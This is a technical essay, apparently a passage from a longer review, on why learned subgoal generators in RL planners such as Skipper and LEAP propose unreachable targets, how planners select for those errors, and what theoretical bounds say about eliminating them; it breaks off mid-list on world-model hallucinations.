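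Suppose γ = 0.95, the goal pays a reward of 1, and each move discounts that reward once. A real route takes 6 moves to checkpoint A and 6 more to the goal, so it is worth 0.95^12, or 0.54. The generator also proposes X, a free cell sealed off by lava. The evaluator estimates that X is 2 moves away and the goal is 4 moves beyond it, so the planner picks X because the route's estimated value is 0.95^6, or 0.74.

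The agent then spends its 8 moves trying to reach X. If it is still 12 moves from the goal after that and then takes the real route, it earns 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If it keeps picking X, it earns nothing.

Even an inaccurate estimate from the evaluator could have prevented this. The planner rejects the route through X if the estimated trip to X is longer than 8 moves. An estimate of 10 would be wrong, because the agent can never reach X, but it would do no harm here. An error matters only if it makes an impossible route look shorter than the best real one, so a wider range of errors is harmful on floors where the real routes are long.

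The agent can never reach X, so it never gets to correct its estimates of X's value or of the distance from X to the goal. If a target is unreachable only from the current state, the agent may have visited it often in other episodes, and its estimates of what follows may be accurate. The only error is then in treating the target as reachable from the current state.

### Why planners select for overestimated targets

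About 8% of the generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were unreachable. If draws are independent, a set of 12 candidates contains at least one of these hallucinated targets 63% of the time (1 − 0.92^12). A planner picks the candidate with the highest estimate. If half of all hallucinated targets had higher estimates than every real route, it would choose one 39% of the time with 12 candidates and 62% of the time with 24, compared with 8% if it picked at random.

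This is a case of the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), their result is that estimates of the alternatives a decision-maker selects are biased upward. This happens even if every estimate is right on average, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages.

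*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. Leaving aside errors that all candidates share, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true gain on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws. κ_K is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 2.07 for 32. If σ is 0.1 and half the variance is noise, the overstatement is about 0.08 with 12 candidates and 0.10 with 32.

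A planner can overestimate an option's value and still choose correctly. *Valuing Winners* treats picking the best option and estimating its value as separate aims. If all candidates are equally prone to error, the one with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, even though the planner expects too much from it. Hallucinated targets break this condition because they are the worst candidates and also get the largest errors, since the evaluator was trained only on real states. The true chance of reaching one is zero, so every error makes it look better than it is.

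A cutoff based on the same estimates offers limited protection. Skipper deletes links it estimates to be longer than 8 moves, so a hallucinated checkpoint stays connected only if the evaluator has badly underestimated its distance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out a simple case of this selection effect. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e, the average error is zero over all measurements but about 1.53e over those in which the change looks beneficial.

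The planner also cannot detect the problem by checking how highly its own model rates the chosen plan. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), an optimiser judged by its own model can exploit every remaining error in that model.

### Skipper plans over a graph

Skipper labels each link in its graph with two estimates: the reward v_ij that the agent will collect between checkpoints i and j, and the discount γ_ij for the length of the trip. It then computes the value of each checkpoint from the values of the others:

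V_i = max over j of (v_ij + γ_ij · V_j)

Skipper starts all values at zero and repeats the calculation five times, which is enough to compare routes of up to five links. The agent heads for the first checkpoint on the best route.

Zhao and colleagues prove that small errors in the links cause only small errors in the value of the plan. The proof requires the error in every discount to be far below (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 at Skipper's γ of 0.99. A hallucinated checkpoint that seems two moves away has an estimated discount of 0.98 and a true discount of 0. That error is almost 10,000 times the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover a graph with such a link.

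The step that cuts 32 candidates to 12 may even favour these checkpoints, because it groups candidates by estimated distance and keeps the most central one in each group. A checkpoint that seems close to everything, like the one that made a 17-move trip look like 2.2 moves, will look central.

The graph still contains real routes when the agent next chooses a checkpoint. Whether the agent escapes a bad checkpoint depends partly on whether the graph has been replaced by then. One version, Skipper-once, keeps the same graph for the whole episode, so the planner can select the same impossible checkpoint again. Another, Skipper-regen, builds a new graph each time it plans.

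Skipper-regen did best on unfamiliar floors. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because it is less likely to get trapped in a poor graph and can adapt better to new situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hallucination, since a new graph may also contain better real checkpoints. Rebuilding also exposes the agent to more hallucinations in total. If one graph has a 63% chance of containing at least one hallucination, the chance that at least one of three graphs does is 95%. But each graph is used for only one choice of checkpoint.

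### LEAP searches for a single chain

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, introduced LEAP for simulated robots that navigate and move objects using camera images. LEAP learns a function V(s, g, t) that predicts how far from g the agent will still be after t moves of trying to get there. The prediction is a negative number, or zero if the agent arrives. To plan a route with K subgoals, LEAP lists the prediction for every link:

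V(s, g₁, t₁), V(g₁, g₂, t₂), …, V(g_K, g, t_{K+1})

It then looks for the sequence of subgoals that brings the whole list closest to zero, scoring each sequence by its worst step. The search starts with many random sequences, keeps the best, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. The agent pursues the first subgoal for a fixed number of moves, then plans again with one subgoal fewer.

Nasiriany and colleagues warn that the predictions are reasonable only for goals that resemble training states. Their search therefore penalises subgoals to which their generative model assigns low probability. The penalty helps exclude meaningless images, but not normal-looking states that are currently unreachable.

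When Zhao and colleagues adapted LEAP to the lava floors, its original generator almost always led to plans with impossible subgoals. They replaced the generator and the distance estimator with Skipper's, but LEAP still often produced delusional plans. They write that this is probably because LEAP searches blindly for short paths and so favours any path whose length it has underestimated.

The scale of the search adds to this. In the 2025 experiments, LEAP scored 512 chains in each of 10 rounds, or about 5,000 in all. If the errors in those scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would average about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for 12 candidates. Chains that share subgoals also share errors, so the true figure is lower, but the search still has far more chances to find a chain whose score is too high.

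One bad subgoal is enough to spoil a chain. At an 8% error rate, 22% of random chains with three subgoals contain at least one hallucination, and 57% of chains with ten subgoals do. If only the last subgoal is impossible, the agent can still reach the first, but doing so may take it in a direction that makes sense only if the rest of the plan works.

Zhao and colleagues encountered this trade-off in SwordShieldMonster. Its larger state space requires more subgoals, but adding them made delusional plans much more frequent. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 floor that the results were hard to analyse, so the researchers used an 8-by-8 floor instead.

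Skipper and this version of LEAP share a generator design, which suggests that planning accounts for much of the difference between them. But their training also differed. For instance, LEAP collected its experience in the 2023 experiments by walking at random. Their published rates of delusional behaviour aren't comparable, because Skipper's counts only the next subgoal, while LEAP's counts subgoals anywhere in the chain.

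### Success over a long horizon

Soh and Lim, in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a general limit for robot controllers that draw their actions from a learned distribution. They define an action as making progress if it is physically valid and the robot can still reach the goal in the steps that remain. If the probability of progress is at most q at every step, the probability of success over T steps is at most q^T. With q = 0.99, this upper bound is 37% over 100 steps and 5% over 300.

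The bound doesn't require the steps to be independent, because q limits the chance of progress at each step given that the agent is still on course. But it depends on how much room there is for mistakes. If the agent has plenty of time, 8 wasted moves lower its return but still count as progress, because the goal remains within reach. If time is short or the mistake is irreversible, the same detour means failure. Replanning can therefore help a great deal in the first case but not in the second.

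Soh and Lim also analyse planners that generate one complete plan after another until a checker accepts one. Each extra attempt may produce a valid plan, but it also gives the checker another chance to accept an invalid one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is valid, and the checker accepts every valid plan but also 1% of the invalid ones. About ten of every eleven plans it accepts will be invalid. The problem is worse on longer tasks because valid plans are rarer.

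### Hallucinated values in background planning

In background planning, the agent never tries to reach the imagined state, but it does learn from that state's value. Dyna adjusts its estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, using an imagined reward r̂ and an imagined next state ŝ:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r̂ + γ · max over a′ of Q(ŝ, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If ŝ doesn't exist, the agent can never visit it to correct its estimated value. That value depends on the agent's initial estimates and how the network generalises, and the update uses this arbitrary number to change the estimated value of a real state.

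Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Hallucinating Value* that moving the values of real states towards those of simulated states makes it harder for the agent to learn a good policy (the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis). They illustrated it with Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. Moving west lowers the agent's horizontal coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a neural network may well predict the same change next to the border and place the agent in a border cell.

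Suppose a real cell beside the border is 20 moves from the goal and therefore worth 0.36 at a discount of 0.95. If the imagined border cell has a starting value of 1, the update moves the value of going west towards 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.5, it rises from 0.36 to 0.66 after one update and to 0.80 after two. Updates to the next cell inward use this inflated value, so the error spreads across the grid. Real attempts to enter the border lower the estimate, but it rises again with more imagined steps.

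### Testing the hypothesis

To test this, Jafferjee and colleagues compared versions of Dyna that differ in whether they learn from the values of imagined states. Some use a *successor model*, which predicts the next state. Others use a *predecessor model*, which predicts what could have come before a real state. The agent can then move the value of the imagined earlier state towards that of the real later one. If the earlier state doesn't exist, the agent has only given a value to a state it will never visit.

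The versions also differ in how many steps each update covers. A one-step update uses the value of the next state, while a multi-step update sums the rewards over several steps and uses the value of the state at the end.

| Version of Dyna | Can real states learn from imagined values? | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|
| Successor model, one-step updates | Yes | Fails |
| Successor model, multi-step updates | Yes | Fails |
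| Predecessor model, one-step updates, several steps back | Yes, if the imagined path returns to a real state | Fails |
| Predecessor model, one-step updates, one step back | No | Succeeds |
| Predecessor model, multi-step updates | No | Succeeds |

The model in this experiment was perfect except for false transitions into and within the border, and border cells started with high values. The three failing versions improved briefly and then stalled. After 100,000 steps, they had assigned high values to real cells near the border, and the agents kept heading there instead of to the goal. Q-learning, which uses the same update on real experience only, did not fail in this way, so the planning updates must have caused the failure. Both successful versions learned faster than Q-learning.

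The false transitions and misleading values were built into Borderworld, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how common it is. The original paper therefore also reports three standard tests with learned models and random starting values: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), catching falling objects (Catcher) and navigating around puddles (Puddle World). All three versions that failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning on every test, and the other two did better.

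The results in an expanded version of the paper are more mixed. With a model trained in advance, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning in Catcher and Puddle World, but two of them beat it in Cartpole. The one-step predecessor version never learns from imagined values, yet it also did worse than Q-learning in Puddle World, probably because it spreads reward information too slowly. The multi-step predecessor version did best overall. These tests support the hypothesis less directly than Borderworld does, because the versions also differ in how quickly they spread values and nobody identified which imagined states were impossible.

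The estimated values of real states can also become inaccurate without being learned directly from an imagined state's value. When the same parameters produce the values of all states, changing an imagined state's value can shift the values of similar real states. The expanded paper argues that this risk is smaller when the imagined state is far from anything the agent has experienced.

An agent drawn to a falsely attractive place collects data there, which may eventually correct the model's error. But this can take a long time, and the model may become less accurate elsewhere. Jafferjee and colleagues also point out that the correction works only for values that are too high. If an imagined state makes a good action look bad, the agent avoids that action and never collects the data that would correct the model.

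## Why better training of the generator does not remove all hallucinations

Zhao and colleagues decided against trying to keep planners from picking unreachable targets by building a generator that never proposes them. They write that hallucinations "cannot be eradicated in general" and that repairing generators case by case has "an unbreakable glass ceiling", but they don't prove either claim. A later proof shows that the hallucination rate of one common kind of generator can't be exactly zero, though it can be very small. The proof doesn't cover Skipper's generator.

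### Crossing the gap between valid outputs

The proof comes from Soh and Lim's *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, which studies robot controllers that turn random noise into an action, as diffusion models do. In their example, a robot has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can pass on the left or right, but any path in between hits the island.

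Suppose one noise value makes the controller go left and another makes it go right. Gaussian noise has no gaps, so a continuous path of possible noise values connects the two. The controller is also continuous, so a small change in the noise causes only a small change in the action. As the noise moves along the path, the action therefore shifts gradually from left to right, and some noise values in between make the controller steer into the island.

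Bad noise values always fill a whole region, which Soh and Lim call the seam. If one noise value produces an action that hits the middle of the island, nearby noise values produce slightly different actions that hit it too. The noise therefore has a positive probability of falling in the seam, even though any single value has probability zero.

The argument assumes that the controller has perfect information about its surroundings, so the collisions aren't due to poor perception. It holds for any training data and any network size. The only ways to avoid the collisions are to stop covering both sides or to give up continuity.

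### How large the seam has to be

Soh and Lim also derive a minimum rate of hallucination. They assume that any two sets of valid actions are at least 2W apart and that a forbidden margin of width W surrounds each set. If the action changes by at most L per unit change in the noise, the noise must change by at least 2W/L to cross a gap of 2W.

How much probability this stretch contains depends on the shape of the noise regions. A result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality identifies the best case, in which flat boundaries divide the regions. If the generator produces valid set i with probability p_i, the hallucination rate H satisfies

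H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) + W/L) − p_i]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. This version assumes the limit L holds for all noise values. The published theorem requires it only within a ball around the origin, and subtracts the probability that the noise falls outside the ball.

Suppose there are two valid sets and the generator produces each with the same probability p. Everything else is a hallucination, so 2p = 1 − H. Substituting this into the bound gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + W/L) ≤ ½, so p can be at most Φ(−W/L), and

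H ≥ 1 − 2Φ(−W/L)

At W/L = 0.1, at least 8% of outputs fall in the gap. A simple generator achieves this minimum using one noise coordinate. It outputs a point in the left set when the coordinate is below −0.1, a point in the right set when it is above 0.1, and interpolates linearly between the two points otherwise. The minimum rises to 12% with four equally likely valid sets and 16% with ten.

Soh and Lim tested this with two-dimensional actions, where the valid actions formed horizontal strips separated by forbidden gaps. They trained a diffusion model and a closely related flow-matching model on valid actions only, then drew a million samples in each setting. Hallucinations increased roughly in line with the number of strips and also rose with W/L. They had to estimate L numerically from the trained networks, so the test supports the predicted trend but doesn't check the exact bound.

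They conclude that more data and better optimisation don't remove the problem, which is true if the aim is a rate of exactly zero. But training can make the network steeper, which raises L and lowers the minimum rate to 0.8% at W/L = 0.01 and 0.08% at 0.001. Steepness has drawbacks, since smooth networks tend to train more stably and designers usually want similar noise to produce similar behaviour. Even a very low rate can matter to a planner that searches widely. A rate of 0.08% would still leave about four hallucinations among 5,000 candidates, roughly the number of chains LEAP scores.

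### Mode interpolation in diffusion models

Image generators had already shown the same kind of failure. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters, or modes, centred on 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from the trained model fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. In a second test with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples again lay only between nearest neighbours.

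A diffusion model estimates the *score*, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. Halfway between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoothed version of this switch, so some samples in the middle aren't pushed strongly enough toward either cluster and stay between them. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the true one, no samples landed between the clusters.

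That result is compatible with the topological argument, because a positive probability can be too small to observe. If we define a hallucination as a number more than six standard deviations from the centre of its cluster, even a perfect model of these clusters would produce about two hallucinations per billion samples.

The hallucination rate also fell with more training data and more denoising steps, so better training did help. The rate between two clusters fell when the researchers moved the clusters further apart, whereas Soh and Lim's bound rises with the width of the gap, but only if L stays the same. The two results are consistent if the network learned a steeper map, with a larger L, for the wider gap.

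Another of their experiments is closer to Skipper's problem. The training images had three columns, which could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. No training image had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated images did. The network had interpolated between its internal representations and produced clear pictures of impossible combinations, rather than blurred averages of real images. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands similarly drew hands with extra or missing fingers.

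Aithal and colleagues could detect many of these errors from the generation process, because the model's prediction of the final image kept changing late in denoising when the sample was going to be a hallucination. Discarding the samples whose predictions varied most removed 95% of the impossible shape images and kept 95% of the valid ones, which would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.3%. For images of hands, the filter removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones.

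One definition of a hallucination is a sample that the training distribution could not have produced. For a planner, what matters is whether a subgoal can be reached, and falling outside the training distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for a subgoal to be unreachable. In a new environment, a reachable state may lie outside the training distribution, while a currently unreachable state may look exactly like the training data. A filter for out-of-distribution samples has no obvious way to detect that unreachable state.

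### Whether the argument carries over to subgoals

Soh and Lim's theorem is about actions, but the proof uses very little that is specific to actions. It also applies to a subgoal generator if three conditions hold for the agent's current state:

- The output changes continuously with the noise.
- The reachable targets form at least two separate pieces, and every output in the gap between them is unreachable.
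- The generator proposes targets in more than one of the pieces.

The second condition fails for single positions in many continuous environments. A wheeled robot that can reach a position in a maze can also reach every position on the way there from its current one, so the reachable positions form a single connected piece. A continuous generator could in principle cover that piece without proposing a point inside a wall. A trained generator may still make mistakes, but this theorem doesn't make them unavoidable.

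The condition does hold when states change in jumps. In SwordShieldMonster, the agent either has the sword or lacks it, and it moves between cells without occupying any position in between. A generator that drew the floor as a continuous image would have to produce some images with a half-present sword or an agent spread across two cells.

It can also hold for whole plans. On a flat floor, a path that passes a pillar on the left can't be shifted to pass it on the right, with both ends fixed, without crossing the pillar. The theorem therefore fits Diffuser's plans that cut through walls better than it fits a single checkpoint. Chains of subgoals are like paths in this respect if each link has to be short.

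Soh and Lim point out that the set of useful actions can be split into separate regions even when the set of safe actions isn't. Two routes may both lead to the goal while everything between them leads to a dead end. Similarly, a subgoal generator could propose a spot directly in front of the pillar. The agent can reach it, so the subgoal isn't hallucinated, but going there wastes time.

Even when all three conditions hold, the 8% figure doesn't transfer to a particular planner, because W and L depend on how the generator represents its targets. For a learned embedding, nobody knows how wide the gaps are.

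### Valid outputs that form a thin set

A generator can also fail when all valid outputs form one connected but very thin set. To grip a mug from the side, for instance, a robot hand can approach from any angle around the mug and at a range of heights, but its distance and orientation have to be almost exactly right.

Suppose an action consists of d numbers, of which k can vary freely, and valid actions lie within a distance δ of the ideal surface. The volume of this thin region is proportional to δ^(d−k) when δ is small. Soh and Lim show that

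H ≥ 1 − C · δ^(d−k) · p_max

C depends on the shape of the surface, and p_max is the highest probability density that the generator reaches near it. With three constrained dimensions, halving the tolerance cuts the volume to an eighth, so the generator needs eight times the density to keep the same bound. In the simulated mug task, two of the action's seven numbers are free, which leaves five constrained dimensions, so halving the tolerance requires 32 times the density.

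A generator can reach such densities in two ways. It can map a large region of noise to a small region of outputs, which Soh and Lim call collapse, or map many separate regions of noise to the same outputs, which they call folding. If it does neither, it hallucinates. Flow-matching models are one-to-one in theory, so they can't fold and have to rely on collapse.

This requirement is less severe than it sounds, because a model that works in many steps can shrink distances a little at each one. Suppose no step shrinks any distance by more than 10%. By Soh and Lim's formula, halving the tolerance in the mug task then requires about five extra steps, and this number hardly changes for much larger outputs. For example, suppose a plan has 256 time steps, each with four numbers for the state and two for the action, or 1,536 numbers in all. If the start and the 512 action values determine the other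 1,020 numbers, those 1,020 are constrained. Halving the tolerance then multiplies the required density by 2^1,020 but adds only four or five steps.

These are minimum requirements, and a trained model may not use its steps well. In the mug task, hallucinations rose sharply as Soh and Lim tightened the tolerance. The result helps explain why generators that refine their output gradually do well on precise tasks, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on their accuracy.

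Thinness matters for subgoals with many parts that must agree, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot or the pixels of an image. It doesn't affect a generator that chooses from a finite list, because the proof assumes that probability is spread smoothly over a continuous space.

### Dropping modes

A continuous generator can reach a zero hallucination rate only by dropping a route. If it always goes left, for example, it has no gap to cross. Soh and Lim describe this as a tension between diversity and safety. If a building's left-hand route is blocked, the route the generator dropped may be the only one that works.

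Making one option rare is a partial version of the same solution. With W/L = 0.1 and two equally common options, hallucinations make up at least 8% of outputs, or about one for every six valid outputs on each side. If the generator goes right only 1% of the time, the minimum falls to 0.7% overall, but that is still about two hallucinations for every three valid outputs on the right. The overall rate can therefore be low even when hallucinations are common relative to valid outputs for unusual routes, which an agent needs when the usual route is closed.

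A similar trade-off exists for text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Discrete choices

A generator can avoid the seam without losing diversity if it first makes a discrete choice, such as "left" or "right", and then uses noise to fill in the details of that route. There is no intermediate choice, so no noise value has to lead into the island. Soh and Lim cite two robot controllers with discrete components that outperformed earlier designs, and they call this evidence suggestive.

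The discrete choice can still be wrong, for example if the generator picks "left" when the left side is blocked. Soh and Lim acknowledge that this design shifts the problem to whatever makes the choice.

Skipper's generator describes the agent's position with six binary digits, and Zhao and colleagues list its space of targets as discrete, so neither of Soh and Lim's bounds applies. Still, around 3% of its proposals in SwordShieldMonster were permanently unreachable and around 5% were currently unreachable, probably because the generator recombines layouts and positions without checking for a path.

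Better training could reduce these errors, and no theorem sets a minimum error rate. But the generator would have to learn which cells the agent can reach on each floor, a task that Skipper's design leaves to the evaluator.

### Projection onto valid outputs

Another option is to let the generator make mistakes and then move each output to the nearest valid one. If the valid outputs form a thin set, this puts the output exactly on the surface, so the generator no longer needs an extreme density. If they form two separate sets, the correction works because it is discontinuous, so two almost identical outputs on either side of the middle of the gap move to opposite sides of the gap.

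Soh and Lim suggest that a low-level controller or touch sensors could correct a robot's grip. They also mention generators that describe actions in coordinates that can represent only valid actions, so no correction is needed.

Both methods require a description of the valid set. Engineers often have one for the joints of a robot arm, but a learning agent on an unfamiliar floor doesn't know in advance which states it can reach. It could replace each proposal with the most similar state in its memory. This would remove permanently unreachable targets if the agent used only memories from the same environment, but it would prevent the agent from proposing places it has never visited. Currently unreachable targets would remain, because the agent may remember them from earlier episodes.

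### A theorem about all computable language models

Zhao and colleagues write that generalisation is "inevitably accompanied by hallucinations", citing experiments by Aithal and colleagues and a theorem about language models from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computer program that answers questions and call any difference from the correct answer a hallucination.

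The proof uses diagonalisation. It numbers all the questions and all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

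The correct answers in this proof depend on the models. Any model fails on some task, but the theorem doesn't identify a task that matters in practice or give a failure rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. They also say that it doesn't apply when a model has a source of information about the correct answers other than training examples, such as a database.

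The lava floor has 144 cells, and SwordShieldMonster has about four times as many states. A simple search outward from the agent's position finds all the reachable states in either gridworld almost instantly, so the theorem can't explain why Skipper's generator gets some of them wrong.

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. Suppose that questions of length n have total probability 2⁻ⁿ, and that a model fails on every question longer than 30 characters. There are infinitely many such questions, but the chance of meeting one is about one in a billion. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as desired. Their proof allows a question to have several acceptable answers,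 which brings it closer to the situation of a subgoal generator. They conclude that diagonalisation can't explain the errors people encounter in practice.

Their guarantee requires some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be. It also doesn't cover cases in which the training data differ from the situations where the model is later used, as they do for an agent on unfamiliar floors.

### A statistical bound for calibrated models

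Kalai and colleagues prove a result that does give a rate. It relates generating valid outputs to the simpler task of recognising them. Take a mixture of half real examples and half randomly chosen errors, and classify each one as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then

generation error ≥ 2 × (classification error) − (valid outputs ÷ possible errors) − δ

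The second term on the right is a ratio of counts. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Here, a model is calibrated if it gives the outputs above the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Standard language-model training tends to make δ small.

The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Vempala studied facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The newer proof needs only a finite set of possible outputs and error-free training data, so it could in principle apply to a generator of states, whatever kind of network it uses.

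For the lava floor, however, the bound is almost uninformative. Suppose a floor has 80 reachable free cells and five that lava seals off, and each possible output is a picture of the agent on one of these 85 cells. The ratio of valid outputs to errors is then 16, and subtracting 16 makes the right-hand side negative. Treating every possible picture as an output would make the ratio tiny, but most random pictures look nothing like a floor and are easy to recognise as errors, so the classification error and the bound would both be close to zero.

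The bound is more likely to be useful for an agent that already has both the sword and the shield. Three quarters of the well-formed states are then unreachable, so the ratio of reachable to unreachable states is about one third. Even so, the bound is positive only if the classification error is above one in six, which is unlikely because it is easy to learn whether a picture shows the agent with both items.

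Skipper may not meet the calibration condition either. It draws its descriptions at random instead of from a distribution fitted to the training data, so δ could be large. The training data can also violate the assumption that it contains no errors. In SwordShieldMonster, pairs chosen by the FUTURE rule satisfy this assumption, but pairs chosen by the EPISODE rule don't.

The bound would be more relevant in an environment with facts that no pattern predicts. If each building had several hundred doors and only one, chosen at random, was an unlocked exit, a generator could learn which one only from experience of that building. A calibrated generator that had to name an exit for each building would often be wrong about buildings it had rarely visited. On the lava floor, by contrast, the layout determines what is reachable, and the agent can see the whole layout.

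Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. In planning, the equivalent is a generator that sometimes proposes no subgoal, or a separate check that discards doubtful subgoals.

### What Zhao and colleagues can conclude

None of these theorems shows that hallucinations "cannot be eradicated" from state generators in general. Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a fixed and easily computed task, and Kalai and colleagues' bound is negative or close to zero on the lava floor. Aithal and colleagues' experiments support the claim better because they show a real generator producing impossible combinations, but they also show the rate falling with more data. Soh and Lim's proof, which appeared after Zhao and colleagues' paper, comes closest to supporting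 the claim, but it applies to continuous generators that cover separate sets of valid targets, and Skipper's isn't continuous.

An evaluator is useful even if a generator that never hallucinates is possible, because generators do hallucinate in practice. The measured rates of 3% and 5% are high enough to matter when a planner has many candidate subgoals to choose from.

In a gridworld, a designer could eliminate hallucinations by building a path search into the generator. The search would need the rules of the environment, such as that lava ends the episode and that the agent can't put down the sword. A learning agent has to discover these rules from experience, and an evaluator can learn how they affect reachability without any change to the generator.

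## Why unfamiliar environments make hallucinations harder to remove

On a familiar floor, a generator can learn from experience which targets the agent can reach. On a new floor, it has to infer this from the agent's observations. The inference can fail because training didn't determine how the generator should interpret them, or because they don't show what is reachable. More varied training can correct only the first problem.

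### Misreading a visible layout

Zhao and colleagues' agents see the whole floor, so a path search could find every reachable cell. But a generator trained on 50 floors may have learned a simpler rule, such as "a free cell with two free neighbours is reachable". That rule is right for most cells on most floors, so training does little to correct it. It fails on a new floor where lava seals off a large region.

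*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which always marks the otter enclosure, or look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better.

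The map contains all the necessary information, but the robot's training is compatible with several ways of reading it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat the robot as if it were in one of several possible environments without knowing which. If P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given the training data D, and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M, the expected return in the new environment is

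E[J_M(π) | D] = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

This holds if the probabilities assumed before training were right. The policy that maximises the average may not be the best in any single environment. For example, looking through windows is never the best choice in a zoo whose map the robot can read, but it is a good one when the robot can't be sure of reading the map correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess what type of clothing each picture showed until it was right, with a penalty for every wrong guess. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same answer at every step. An agent that moved on to its next most likely answer did equally well in training and better on new pictures. Skipper-once, which never replaces its graph, can get stuck on an impossible checkpoint in the same way.

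### Two mazes that look the same

Suppose an agent sees only part of a maze. It can see a closed door 4 moves away and a route that reaches the goal in 30 moves. In maze A, the door opens onto a room 6 moves from the goal. In maze B, the door has a solid wall behind it. The agent sees the same things in both mazes.

The generator receives the same input in both mazes, so it proposes the hidden room with the same probability q. The room doesn't exist in maze B, so the generator hallucinates there with probability q. In maze A the room provides a real shortcut, which the generator leaves out with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 1 for any network and any training data. Setting q to zero prevents the hallucination, but the agent then takes 30 moves instead of 10 in maze A. An evaluator with the same input can't distinguish the mazes either.

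Experience of other mazes helps only by showing how often such doors lead to rooms. Let p be that probability. The agent spends 4 moves getting to the door, then 6 more if the room exists. If it doesn't, the agent needs 34 more, 4 to walk back and 30 for the visible route. The expected total is

4 + 6p + 34(1 − p) = 38 − 28p

This is less than 30 if p is above 2/7 (about 29%), so the agent can be right to try the door even when the room probably doesn't exist. A filter that rejected every target less than 50% likely to exist would choose wrongly whenever p was between 29% and 50%.

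One way to handle this is to target the door instead of the room. *Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (2023) describes a planner that places its subgoals on the boundaries between free and unseen space. For each boundary, a learned model estimates how likely the robot is to reach the goal by exploring beyond it, and how much travel that would take. The boundary is a real place, so the planner can act on a guess about the hidden space without treating the room as a known state. This requires a clear border between what the robot has seen and what it hasn't, which a map provides but a learned embedding may not.

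The agent may also have seen something elsewhere that settles the question. *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information* (2023) argues that a robot generally can't predict unseen space well from its immediate surroundings, but that information from elsewhere in the environment may determine where it should go. For example, an agent that remembers a floor plan from the entrance can tell the mazes apart if it has learned to read floor plans.

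### A world model that redraws new mazes

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, measured how much worse a model performs in environments it has never seen. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. The recordings include every action and reward, and each task has a working simulator. They trained a world model, which predicts future video frames from actions, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other 10 for testing.

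The model has 350 million parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4, a recent version of Dreamer. An encoder compresses each frame to 4,096 numbers, about 1/37 of the original. A dynamics model predicts the next compressed frame from the previous ones and the action, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The encoder and decoder together form the tokenizer. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

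- *Perceptual hallucination*: the tokenizer changes the scene before the model has predicted anything.
- *Action-marginalised hallucination*: the predicted future barely depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
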